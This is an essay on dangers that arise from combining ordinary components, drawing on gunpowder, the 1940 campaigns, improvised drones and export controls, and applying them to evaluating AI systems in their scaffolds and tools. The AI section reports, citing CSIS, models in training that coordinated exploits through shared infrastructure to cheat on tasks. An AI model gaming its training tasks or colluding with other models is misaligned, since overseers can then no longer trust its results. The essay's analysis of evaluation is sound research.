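# Historical cases where risk came from combining ordinary technologies, and what they imply for assessing AI

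## What it means for danger to come from a combination

Gunpowder, the first explosive, is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), sulphur and charcoal. Alchemists in China probably discovered it by accident in or before the ninth century. According to *Gunpowder* (Yoke, 2008), they had been using sulphur and saltpetre for centuries in attempts to make gold or an elixir of immortality, and charcoal was one of their laboratory fuels. *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (Needham, 1979) traces the first reference to the mixture to a Taoist book whose author strongly advised against making it. Some alchemists who had made it had singed their beards and burned down the building they were working in.

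In war, industry, finance and software, dangers have appeared when people combined parts that looked ordinary individually. Such dangers are hard for risk assessors to judge, because they usually assess something large by checking its parts. People who test AI systems now have the same difficulty.

A component is a part that someone can obtain, describe and assess by itself, such as a sack of saltpetre, a radio, a loan or an AI model. A package is a set of components that people use together, along with the people, permissions and procedures that make them work. Permissions are easy to forget, but changing them changes the package. When the Chin Tartars attacked the city of Kaifêng in 1126, the defenders had catapults, crossbows and gunpowder bombs. In a memoir that Needham quotes, the official Li Kang recalls that a colleague had ordered the crews not to use the catapults even when the enemy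 came near. Li Kang then took over and told them to shoot, and that night they set off the bombs as well. Nothing in the account suggests that the hardware had changed.

### The interaction effect

The interaction effect is the part of a package's risk that is left after adding up what each component contributes alone. Let R stand for the probability of some particular harm over some particular period. For two components A and B, the interaction effect I is

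I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The last term adds back, once, the background risk, which is the risk that exists with neither part present. R(A) and R(B) each include this risk, so subtracting both removes it twice.

Suppose the chance of harm is 1% with either part alone, 30% with both, and 0% with neither. The interaction, I, is then 30 − 1 − 1 + 0, or 28 percentage points. An assessor who examined the parts separately and made no mistakes would add the two risks and report 2%.

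Epidemiologists use the same expression. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos exposure only, 0.95% with smoking only, and 4.50% with both. I is therefore 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk for people with both exposures.

Whether a combination is worse than its parts would suggest depends on the scale. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the two effects simply multiplied, both together would raise the risk about 52 times. They raise it 40.9 times, so on the ratio scale the combination is less bad than the parts would suggest. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both exposures have any effect, they must interact on either the ratio scale or the additive scale, so the claim that two things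 "interact" is close to empty unless one says which scale is meant and why it was chosen.

They care about the additive scale because it shows how many people an intervention would protect. Clearing asbestos from the homes of a hundred smokers would prevent about 3.6 cancers, and doing the same for a hundred non-smokers would prevent about 0.6, yet prioritizing by ratio would put the non-smokers' homes first. The additive scale is also useful for dangerous combinations because the risk with neither part present is often zero, and a ratio to zero has no meaning.

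The interaction term I can also be negative. A seat belt in a drawer does nothing, but in a car it lowers the chance of death, so the car and belt together carry less risk than the sum of their separate risks. Many safeguards work like this, so assessing components on their own can overstate a danger as well as miss one. With three components, as in gunpowder, I is R(all three) minus the three single risks plus twice the background risk. This value includes both the effects of pairs and any effect that requires all three.

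Measuring I properly requires results from four groups. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes how medical researchers form these groups. One group receives both treatments, two receive one treatment and a control for the other, and the fourth receives only controls. We rarely have all four numbers for historical cases, so for most of them the formula helps us state the question clearly, but any value for I is a rough judgement.

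### What counts as unremarkable

A case is relevant here only if it had a large interaction effect and its parts were unremarkable. A part counts as unremarkable if the people who assessed it *at the time* saw no special danger in it. What they said afterwards does not count. The sociologist Charles Perrow gives an example of why in *Accidents, Normal*. The US workplace safety agency inspected a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia and declared it very safe. Shortly afterwards the plant leaked toxic gas, and hospitals treated about a hundred people. The inspectors went back, concluded that an accident had been likely, and fined the company.

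So the evidence has to come from before the harm: old inspection reports, price lists, export lists, prescriptions. Saltpetre does well here. Butler and Moffett (2007), in *A Chinese Medieval Treatment for Angina*, discuss a medical manuscript, perhaps of the seventh century, whose author prescribed it for acute heart pain, as a powder to put under the patient's tongue. (This may even have worked. Bacteria under the tongue turn the nitrate into nitrite, which relieves angina, so the remedy needed a combination as well.)

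An unremarkable ingredient can still be dangerous. Charcoal burns, as everyone who cooked on it knew. Needham also mentions Chinese writers who reported that saltpetre could cause flare-ups and explosions, so gunpowder is an imperfect example. Whether an ingredient counts as unremarkable can also change over time. In 1073 the Song court forbade its subjects to trade sulphur and saltpetre across the border with the rival Liao state. By then officials did consider the ingredients special, because they knew what the mixture could do. It is therefore fairer to judge the ingredients as people saw them before that knowledge spread.

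Some dangerous combinations don't meet the definition. A nuclear weapon fails the test because its fissile material alone would alarm any assessor, however much the other parts add to the danger. A known poison in a new container also fails. The container may make the poison far more deadly, which would make I large, but the assessor already had good reason to examine the poison.

Ten thousand copies of one harmless program are harder to classify. If each copy independently adds a small risk, the risks roughly add up and I is near zero. But if each copy sends one request a second to the same server, ten thousand of them can bring it down even though one alone does no harm. The formula then gives a large positive number. It still seems better to call this quantity rather than combination, because an assessor with a single copy can foresee the trouble by asking what happens if there are many,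 without knowing about any other part. There is no sharp line between the two, but once the copies take on different jobs and pass each other messages, she can no longer foresee the trouble this way, and the arrangement between them has become a component in its own right.

### Dual-use goods, normal accidents and emergence

A dual-use good is a single item with both civilian and military uses, so a government can put it on a list. An interaction effect comes from a set of items, some of which may be too ordinary for anyone to think of listing. For example, by about 950 Chinese soldiers had the fire-lance, a hand-held flame-thrower that depended on a bamboo stem as well as gunpowder.

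An emergent property is one that a whole has but no single part has, such as the wetness of water or the congestion of traffic. The interaction effect is the narrow case where that property is the probability of a stated harm.

Of the related ideas, Perrow's "normal accident" is the closest to danger from combination and the easiest to confuse with it. Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It depends on two features of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between components that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the state of others. A dam is tightly coupled but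 simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can always stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, small failures will eventually interact and bring it down. He called such accidents "normal" because nobody can design them away.

Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Perrow argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted.

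This is plainly a danger from combination, but Perrow's category is narrower in two ways. First, his accidents begin with failures. Dulac and colleagues point out in a footnote that accidents can also happen when every component is working as it should. Gunpowder, for example, explodes without any ingredient failing. Second, Perrow requires that everyone was trying hard to be safe. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) excludes Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 2008 financial crisis because people ignored warnings or cut corners. That restriction makes sense in a theory of unavoidable accidents, but less so here, since the interaction effect can be just as large when the people involved are careless or, like the gunners at Kaifêng, want the explosion.

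Perrow concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (spare parts and backup devices), which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its links, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Dulac and colleagues seem to be right, at least for interaction effects, because an interaction effect belongs to a configuration, meaning a specific choice of components and settings, and people can choose a different one.

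Perrow also argues that in modular systems, where a failure in one unit cannot cascade into the rest, engineers can test the units independently and need not test the whole. Checking parts one by one is good enough roughly when a system is modular in this sense.

### How the danger arises

Historical cases fall fairly well under three mechanisms, though many involve more than one.

Components are complements when each is more useful with the others present. An empty bamboo tube can carry water and loose gunpowder burns in a heap, but a soldier with both has a weapon. Assessors underestimate complements when they judge each part by what it can do alone.

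Other hazards depend on surroundings, so the same part can be safe in one place and lethal in another. Some chemicals, for example, are stable until they touch something else. Perrow describes a vapour cloud big enough to destroy the Florida suburb beneath it. The cloud did not ignite because it was night and no cars were about to provide a spark. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that had the same potential, but the other conditions for a disaster were absent each time. The typical mistake is to apply a safety judgement made in the old surroundings to the new ones.

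The remaining mechanism is feedback, where one component's output returns to it through another component and grows on the way. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl, even though both work properly. Feedback takes time to build, so a test that stops early will underestimate R, and therefore I.

### AI models and what surrounds them

In AI, a model is a trained network before anyone connects anything to it. In practice, it is a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it take many steps, use tools and keep notes. The model becomes part of a package when it is combined with a scaffold, data, a user and permission to do things such as send email or spend money. An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, often before release. Google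 DeepMind's *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, an early framework for such tests, proposed that developers check whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how prone it is to use them for harm. The paper already acknowledged that an AI system need not supply every ingredient of a disaster, and that evaluators would miss some risks that depend too heavily on things outside the model.

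A more recent account, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from those outside factors. It separates impressive skills from dangerous capabilities. A skill counts as dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint" on some realistic route to harm. CSIS calls the danger significant if more people can then cause the harm, or can cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of detection. CSIS pictures a ladder up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given person or group, and the rungs are their money, expertise, materials, staff and access. AI can add rungs, but which ones matter depends on the rungs already there. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives almost nothing to a novice without centrifuges, but may give rather more to a state with a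 civilian nuclear industry.

CSIS cites two results that show the gap between a skill and an outcome. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. These were separate experiments with models that are now old, so the comparison is limited evidence. But we would expect these results if the missing components were in the hands-on laboratory work.

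A system's surroundings can also add danger. CSIS cites a timeline of a 2026 incident at OpenAI, which says that models in training accidentally received impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. Evaluators who studied one of those models in isolation would have missed this coordination, because the model would have had no channel to the others.

How AI should be assessed depends on how large the interaction effects are. If they are small, evaluators can test a model once and rely on the result in every package that includes it, which saves repeating the test many times. If they are large, a reassuring result for the model is weak evidence about the same model with a web browser, a company's passwords and a week to work. Somebody would have to test that package, and it is not obvious who, because the company that trained the model often does not know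 what its customers will attach to it. Every evaluation already tests some small package, since an evaluator must at least write a prompt and decide how long the answer may be. The practical disagreement is about how much of the real package to include.

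## Parts that matter only together: tanks, radios and radar in 1940

In May 1940 Germany attacked France and its neighbours and defeated them in six weeks. That summer the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to defeat Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) and failed. In both campaigns, the losing side already had much of the same equipment as the winning side but had not combined it in the same way.

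Both cases are examples of complements. With V for how much an army can do, tanks and radios are complements if

V(tanks and radios) − V(tanks) > V(radios) − V(neither)

Equivalently, the interaction effect, measured in capability instead of risk, is greater than zero. In the extreme case, a part adds nothing until the others are present.

### The German attack on France

In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Hundley (1999) examined "revolutions in military affairs", defence analysts' term for changes in how armies fight that make a leading power's main skill obsolete or create a new one. Hundley found that when technology drove such a change, it was usually a combination of technologies. The intercontinental missile, for example, needed a long-range rocket, a light fusion warhead and accurate guidance. German blitzkrieg ("lightning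 war") in 1940 needed the tank, the two-way radio and the dive bomber. Tanks broke through near Sedan on 13 and 14 May and reached the English Channel on the 20th. Radios let commanders redirect them on the way, and dive bombers attacked the French guns that might have stopped them.

Hundley adds that hardware was never enough, and that every successful case also had a doctrine, meaning an agreed way to use the equipment, and an organisation to match. The German doctrine was to break through with fast armoured forces and drive deep into the enemy's rear. The organisation was the panzer division, which gathered the available tanks into a few specialised units. Doctrine and organisation are also parts of the package, but an inventory of equipment would not include them.

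*Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay in The National Interest by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, describes the British attack at Cambrai in November 1917. Nearly 500 tanks, supported by aircraft and some wireless sets, broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but the British commanders had not planned what to do next. Their tanks also broke down, their aircraft could carry few bombs, and their wireless sets were unreliable and had a short range. The British therefore had an early version of every device on Hundley's list by 1917, but it took more than twenty years for anyone to combine them into a blitzkrieg.

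The list is probably too short, because it leaves out fighter aircraft. The German dive bomber, the Stuka, was slow and easy to shoot down, and the Luftwaffe had meant to retire it by the end of 1939, as the historian John Terraine notes in a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the proceedings of an RAF symposium. Yet in May 1940 Stukas so terrified French gunners that they abandoned their guns along whole divisional sectors. Terraine attributes this to the more than 1,200 German fighters that controlled the sky and let the Stukas work undisturbed.

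The infantry was another essential part. On 15 May the tanks of the 1st Panzer Division were separated from their infantry near the village of Chagny. A single French rifle company, with some horse cavalry and a few anti-tank guns, turned most of them back. The Germans got through only when their infantry threatened the defenders from behind. Lists of what made a combination work tend to include the new parts and omit those everyone took for granted, such as infantry.

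### Why counting tanks gave the wrong forecast

Nine months before the attack, Winston Churchill described the French army as the most perfectly trained mobile force in Europe, according to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*. Germany had no advantage in tank numbers on either of two counts. The military historian Robert Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), puts each side at a little over 2,400 tanks on the western front, not counting command vehicles. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* gives France over 3,200 and Germany about 2,400, before adding the British and Belgian tanks.

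The Germans had no advantage in armour or guns either. Many of their tanks carried only machine guns or a small 20 mm cannon, and French tanks usually had thicker armour. But French tanks were not better in every way. The most common model, the Renault R35, was slow because the army wanted it to keep pace with infantry. *Light, medium, heavy tanks and armored cars*, from Tanks Encyclopedia, points out that French turrets held only one man. He had to command the tank, load and fire its weapons, and sometimes work the radio, so he could not keep up with several opponents at once. Even a single tank depends on its armour, guns and crew working together, and a comparison of armour and guns leaves out the crew.

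The larger differences were in communication and organisation. Germany had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as France, according to HistoryNet's 2006 review of a history of the campaign by Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French units rarely took less than two or three days. When General Weygand took over the French command, his headquarters had one telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon to two every day.

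The French had also scattered their tanks. By Doughty's count, France had three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions, distributed among eight armies. Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions and massed most of those together. Hundley overstates the French dispersal when he writes that they spread their tanks more or less equally among all their divisions.

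How much a tank added to an army depended on what else the army had. A tank that could receive new orders in minutes and had a hundred others beside it was worth much more than one that supported an infantry battalion and waited two days for instructions. Counting tanks missed this difference. Because the totals were about equal, anyone relying on them would have expected a long and even struggle, as most German staff officers did.

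France could have built the same combination. *A Clash of Military Cultures* finds that France had a clear lead in tanks and motor vehicles in the 1920s. Doughty traces its failure to politics. French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", a mass of citizen soldiers who would defend the country but never start a war. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed an armoured force of 100,000 professionals. His proposal tied the armoured division to the professional army, which the left feared, and the Socialist leader Léon Blum thought the idea was a menace to peace. To foresee the French weakness, an assessor would have had to follow arguments about conscription as well as tank production.

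### How British air defence worked

In Britain the defenders had the better package. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding had run RAF Fighter Command since 1936, and the aviation writer Derek Wood, in the volume that Probert and Cox edited, follows a typical raid through Dowding's system:

1. A radar station on the coast detects aircraft gathering over France. It reports their position and height to the filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters.
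2. The reports from different stations overlap and disagree. The filter room's staff match up those that belong to the same raid, throw out the false ones, straighten the zigzags and give the raid a number.
3. The filter room passes the cleaned-up track by telephone to regional headquarters called Groups, and they pass it on to the Sectors, each of which controls several airfields.
4. The radar covers only the sea. Once the raid crosses the coast, some 30,000 members of the Observer Corps track it from the ground.
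5. The Group decides which Sectors should respond, and their squadrons take off. A Sector controller steers the pilots by radio until their leader sees the enemy and takes over.

Several of these parts worked poorly on their own. In his official despatch, printed in The Gazette, Dowding wrote that radar's estimates of numbers were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent. Observers often could not see high-flying formations. But radar gave warning early enough for the fighters to wait on the ground, and observers could correct a bad count when the raid crossed the coast in clear weather. The Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020) explains that this warning spared squadrons from flying standing patrols, which would have tired the pilots and burned fuel, so they met the enemy with full tanks. Radar therefore made each fighter more useful, and without fighters it could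 only have warned people that bombers were coming.

### What German intelligence knew

Germany had helped to pioneer radar, yet its main pre-war intelligence study of Britain left radar out. So did the Luftwaffe's assessment of 16 July 1940, which rated the Luftwaffe "clearly superior". The German historian Horst Boog, also in Probert and Cox, shows that poor communication was part of the problem. By late July the Luftwaffe's signals branch, under General Wolfgang Martini, had worked out roughly how the British radar system functioned and had overheard controllers giving orders to fighters. But Martini did not answer to the chief of staff and did not always tell the intelligence staff what he knew.

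On 7 August the head of intelligence, Joseph Schmid, told the air fleets that radar control would tie British fighters to their ground stations, stop them from concentrating quickly, and break down under a mass attack. WW2Today's *The Role Of Intelligence In The Battle Of Britain* notes that squadrons could in fact change bases at a moment's notice. Schmid saw that radar, radio and fighters would affect one another, but he thought the connection made the fighters less useful, when it made them more useful.

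The Luftwaffe nevertheless attacked the radar stations, as Dowding had expected it might. The attacks were sporadic and soon stopped. German commanders found that they could not destroy the lattice masts, and they believed the operators worked in bomb-proof bunkers, although most were in huts. After bombs badly damaged the station at Poling, the RAF set up a mobile transmitter in nearby woods within about a day and a half. Martini's listeners heard the signals resume and concluded that the system was intact. After the war, the fighter commander Adolf Galland called the British network "a very bitter surprise".

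The network deserves only part of the credit. Schmid also underestimated British fighter production, putting it at 200 a month, less than half the real figure. German fighters had fuel for only about twenty minutes over south-east England, and British pilots who baled out often landed in friendly territory. Even people who knew the correct numbers could misjudge the battle. Air Chief Marshal Christopher Foxley-Norris told the symposium that he had once written a staff college exercise on it. He applied the usual considerations, such as the balance of forces, and found that "the Germans must win", so his superior told him to fudge the exercise.

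### When every part is necessary

A simple model helps to explain why such packages take people by surprise. Suppose a package needs n components, and that each is available with some probability, independently of the others. The chance of having the whole package is then the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose four of five necessary components are easy to get, with a probability of 0.9 each, and the fifth is rare, at 0.01. P, the probability of getting all five, is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. If the fifth becomes as easy to get as the others, P rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Making the other four certain instead would raise P only to 1%. The fifth is a bottleneck component, the one necessary component that is scarce or hard to make, so controlling it controls the whole.

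A risk estimate that is low because one part is missing holds only until that part becomes available. An assessor who reported 0.7% before the change was right, but afterwards that figure is too low by a factor of ninety, even though the other four parts have not changed.

The parts are rarely independent, since an army that buys tanks will probably train radio operators as well. The main result does not require independence, though. The full package cannot be more common than its rarest part, so P starts at 1% or less. After the change, each of the five parts is missing 10% of the time, so the chance that one or more is missing is at most 50%, and P is at least 50%.

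The model also explains why the last part to arrive gets the credit or the blame. Suppose two of the five parts are rare, at 0.01 each, so that P is about 0.007%. P rises to 0.7% when one of them becomes common, and to 59% when the other does too. The two parts are equally necessary, and each change multiplies P by ninety. But the first change adds less than one percentage point and the second adds 58, so people remember whichever part came second.

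Britain had much of the organisation for air defence before it had radar. According to Wood, London's air defences already used gridded maps, standard counters and timed reports in 1918. They lacked a good way to detect distant aircraft, and the army's sound locators were useless. In 1935 an experiment showed that radar was possible, and radar has since received much of the credit. In Germany the devices came first and the organisation later. The National Interest essay observes that in 1940 both sides had modern aircraft and radios, with armoured forces of roughly equal size and quality, and attributes the German victory mainly to "intellectual breakthroughs". That fairly describes what differed between the two sides, but an army with the German doctrine and no radios would also have been in trouble.

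Real packages often depend less on each part than they do in the model. Hundley says only that the chances of success are "much less" without one of the elements on his list. Having all of them doesn't guarantee success either, and he thinks there have probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. Some parts also have substitutes. The RAF, for example, had spare operations rooms and mobile radar. If a radar station and an independent spare each work with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one works is 0.99. Other parts help without being necessary. The defence held in 1940 even though the RAF had no proper sea rescue service, its fighter pilots carried no dinghies, and many drowned.

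### Was it mostly luck?

Many historians would object that this account makes the German victory in France look too orderly. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, argues that the victory was not inevitable. Frieser finds that German leaders had prepared for years of fighting, as in the First World War, and had not planned a blitzkrieg. The attack through the Ardennes was a gamble, and only one of the six main attempts to cross the river Meuse near Sedan succeeded at once. An account on Weapons and Warfare argues that the Germans won partly because their High Command lost control. On 14 May General Heinz Guderian turned his tanks west without waiting and pulled the rest of the army after him, while his superiors repeatedly tried to slow the tanks down.

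The French helped the German advance by failing to concentrate their tanks. *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of a book by Lloyd Clark, says that doing so would have given them several chances to disrupt or even stop it. In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze calls the story of superior German technology a myth. He points instead to classical principles of warfare and a very risky decision to commit the whole Luftwaffe to the first assault.

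Much of this is compatible with danger from combination. Tooze's and Hundley's arguments both count against the idea that better machines won. An interaction effect also doesn't have to be planned. Gunpowder was probably an accident, and in 1940 the Germans were nearly as surprised as the French by what their army could do. Assessors who rely on the builders of a package to know its capabilities may therefore be misled. Some of the German combination was deliberate, though. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* says German tanks had radios because Guderian had ordered them. HistoryNet's admiring review of Frieser's book also remarks that the campaign the book describes, which was fast, daring and confusing to the enemy, sounds rather like a blitzkrieg.

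French errors are hard to separate from the effects of Germany's combination of tanks and radios. An army that needs two days to act on an order will make many mistakes against one that needs minutes, and some of what looks like bad luck came from this difference. But the Allies also sent some of their best troops north into Belgium, away from the main attack, and better radios would not have corrected that plan.

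The objection weakens any claim about the size of the effect. Nobody can rerun the campaign without the radios, and one victory is weak evidence of how likely victory was. If the Germans had a one-in-three chance of winning quickly, forecasting a long war was reasonable, even though the forecast turned out wrong. The better argument against counting tanks would hold even if the Germans had lost. The count left out important things that an assessor could have checked before the battle, such as how many radio operators each army had and how long its units took to act on an order.

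The German leaders drew a bolder conclusion. They had improvised blitzkrieg in France, but in 1941 they adopted it as a planned strategy and invaded the Soviet Union. It failed there, where the distances were far greater and the enemy could lose whole armies and keep fighting.

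## Weapons from commercial goods, and the limits of controlling parts

In 1940 only an industrial state could build tanks or radar, so its rivals could try to count them. Many parts of modern weapons are now ordinary goods that anyone can order. When every necessary part is easy to get, the main obstacle is the skill and organisation to put them together. But governments still control exports largely item by item.

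### The Islamic State's hobby drones

In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers were examining a small drone when a bomb inside it exploded and killed them. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, counts this as the first time the Islamic State killed with a bomb-laden drone. By January 2017 the group was also dropping small munitions from quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly. That spring it made from 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. The general in charge of US special operations described a 24-hour period when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. The drones flew below the American aircraft that controlled the sky, and the troops could only shoot back with small arms.

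The package consisted of a commercial drone, a few cheap additions and a small munition. It is a less clear example than gunpowder of risk from combining ordinary technologies, because any assessor would worry about the munition. But the group already had plenty of munitions, and the drone let it deliver them from the air. Drones also made its older weapons more useful, because drone operators corrected mortar fire and guided suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul.

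The direct toll was modest. Military officials believed that the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people, though a surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was treating at least ten wounded a day. The engineering was also modest, and Rassler quotes one description that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have done it. The administration was more impressive. Iraqi forces found forms on which drone crews had filled in checklists before and after each flight and marked the type of mission. The group also held territory with factories and produced weapons to common standards. A group with the same parts but none of these advantages would probably have had only a few armed hobby drones.

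Rassler traces part of the supply to two Bangladeshi brothers who ran technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015, they bought drone parts and other equipment, apparently legally, from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. Several orders went to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border town held by the Islamic State. On one day in March 2015, one of the brothers placed the same $1,376 order with one company twelve times. An export official inspecting an antenna or a camera mount would have seen nothing wrong. The address and the repeated orders were better clues, but only the seller knew about them.

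No single seller could see much of the package. Conflict Armament Research, a group that tracks weapons, traced nine recovered drones to their points of sale. Seven came from different distributors in or run from Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, and none of these distributors was among the brothers' known suppliers.

Police action slowed this network but did not stop it. An air strike killed one brother in December 2015, and police arrested associates in Britain and Bangladesh within days. The other brother kept buying through a new company until Spanish police arrested him in September 2017. Observers reported only seven Islamic State drones that month. By then the United States and its partners had attacked the group's drone engineers, operators and suppliers, and the group had lost Mosul. These setbacks probably mattered more than any restriction on sales.

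### Small drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine use small drones on a far larger scale. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Apart from the munition, they are made from the kinds of parts hobby shops sell, such as motors, batteries, cameras and radios.

Figures published in 2026 for the share of casualties caused by drones range from 70% to 96%. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence agency, gives 70 to 80% of the killed and wounded on both sides. The Kyiv Independent gives around 80%. The highest figure is President Zelenskyy's, for Russian losses in March. He said that drones had killed or severely wounded 33,988 Russian troops, and artillery and everything else 1,363, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026).

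The 96% figure is probably too high. As Semafor points out, drones film their victims, while analysts see few of the casualties that artillery causes. If Ukraine's count of drone casualties for March is right but drones' true share was 80%, other weapons caused about 8,500 casualties that month, and Ukraine recorded only a sixth of them. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, but it is a share of strikes rather than casualties, and a strike may hit a vehicle or miss.

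The absolute numbers are large on any of these estimates. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and 25 October, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry is a party to the war, though it says it has video of every strike.

A percentage for drones alone also leaves out some of their effect. The Latvian agency notes that both armies use drones to find targets and correct artillery fire. A soldier killed by a shell counts as an artillery death, even if the gunners would have missed without the drone. When two parts are complements, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

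### The strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack bombers parked deep inside Russia, in an operation called Spiderweb. The Security Service of Ukraine's own account, *June 1, 2025*, says that 117 FPV drones struck four airfields after a year and a half of preparation. It claims the attack destroyed 41 aircraft and caused more than $7 billion in damage. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds that Ukraine also targeted a fifth base, but the munitions exploded on the way.

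Outside analysts have confirmed much less. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images showed 15 aircraft destroyed and that drone footage suggested up to 23. It describes the Ukrainian claim as 41 aircraft "damaged or destroyed", and the inclusion of damaged aircraft would explain part of the gap. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* counts 13 destroyed at two of the bases, and Air Data News reports an American estimate of about a dozen. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* gives Russia's own figures as 11 aircraft and $26 million. That is about $2.4 million per aircraft, which is implausibly little for a strategic bomber.

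Even 15 aircraft would mean one for every eight drones. The drones could not have flown to these bases from Ukraine, because the most remote was thousands of kilometres from the front. Cargo trucks carried them close, apparently without arousing suspicion. Someone who judged the danger to a Siberian airfield by the range of a small drone would have put it near zero, and the truck would have looked like an ordinary delivery.

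### Foreign electronics in Russian weapons

Russia's own advanced weapons depend on parts nearly as ordinary. In 2022 researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured, shot down or found abandoned. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* reports that they found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most from the United States. One chip in a cruise missile was dated 1988. HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022) reports that many of the parts cost a few dollars and are also used in household goods such as microwave ovens.

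More than 80 of the 450 parts had been under US export control since at least 2014, so a seller would have needed a licence to ship them to Russia. They reached Russian weapons factories anyway, although Russia may have bought some before the controls began. Most of the other 370 or so needed no licence, and controlling them would have meant licensing much of the world's trade in consumer electronics.

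Jack Watling, who co-wrote the study, told the BBC that Russia would be unable to replace the equipment it had used up if the West could deny it these components. The United States and its allies banned sales of many chips to Russia after the invasion. But according to the campaign group B4Ukraine, Reuters reviewed customs records and found that more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronics reached Russia in roughly the first three months of the war.

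Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public catalogue that provides newer counts. In April 2025 it listed 4,672 parts from 164 weapons, and by March 2026 it listed 5,534 from 190 (DroneXL, 2026). LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) gives the August figures, 5,816 parts from 202 weapons. The number of parts per weapon stayed at about 29 throughout, so the catalogue grew mainly because the Ukrainians examined more weapons, and its growth isn't evidence of increasing dependence on imports. The totals are also hard to compare with RUSI's 450, which counted each kind of part once.

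The parts' manufacturing dates are better evidence that supply continues. In the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026), a press release from July, the sanctions commissioner Vladyslav Vlasiuk said that parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and China. These parts cannot be prewar stock, and they went from the factory to weapons recovered by Ukraine in at most eighteen months.

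### How Iraq's purchases changed export law

Governments had faced this problem with Iraq. In April 1990 British customs officers seized several huge steel tubes at Teesport. The paperwork described them as pipes for a petrochemical plant, but they were sections of barrel for an enormous gun, and most of the set had already reached Iraq. The two steel firms that made the tubes had asked the trade department in 1988 whether they needed export licences, and officials had said no.

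Iraq bought machine tools, electronics and chemical equipment from Western firms throughout the 1980s, often openly. At first, supplier countries responded with longer lists of controlled goods. In 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, a group of countries that became the Australia Group began to coordinate their controls on the ingredients. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. It had bought much of its equipment without breaching the existing nuclear export lists, which mainly covered items designed for nuclear use. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, added a list of dual-use goods.

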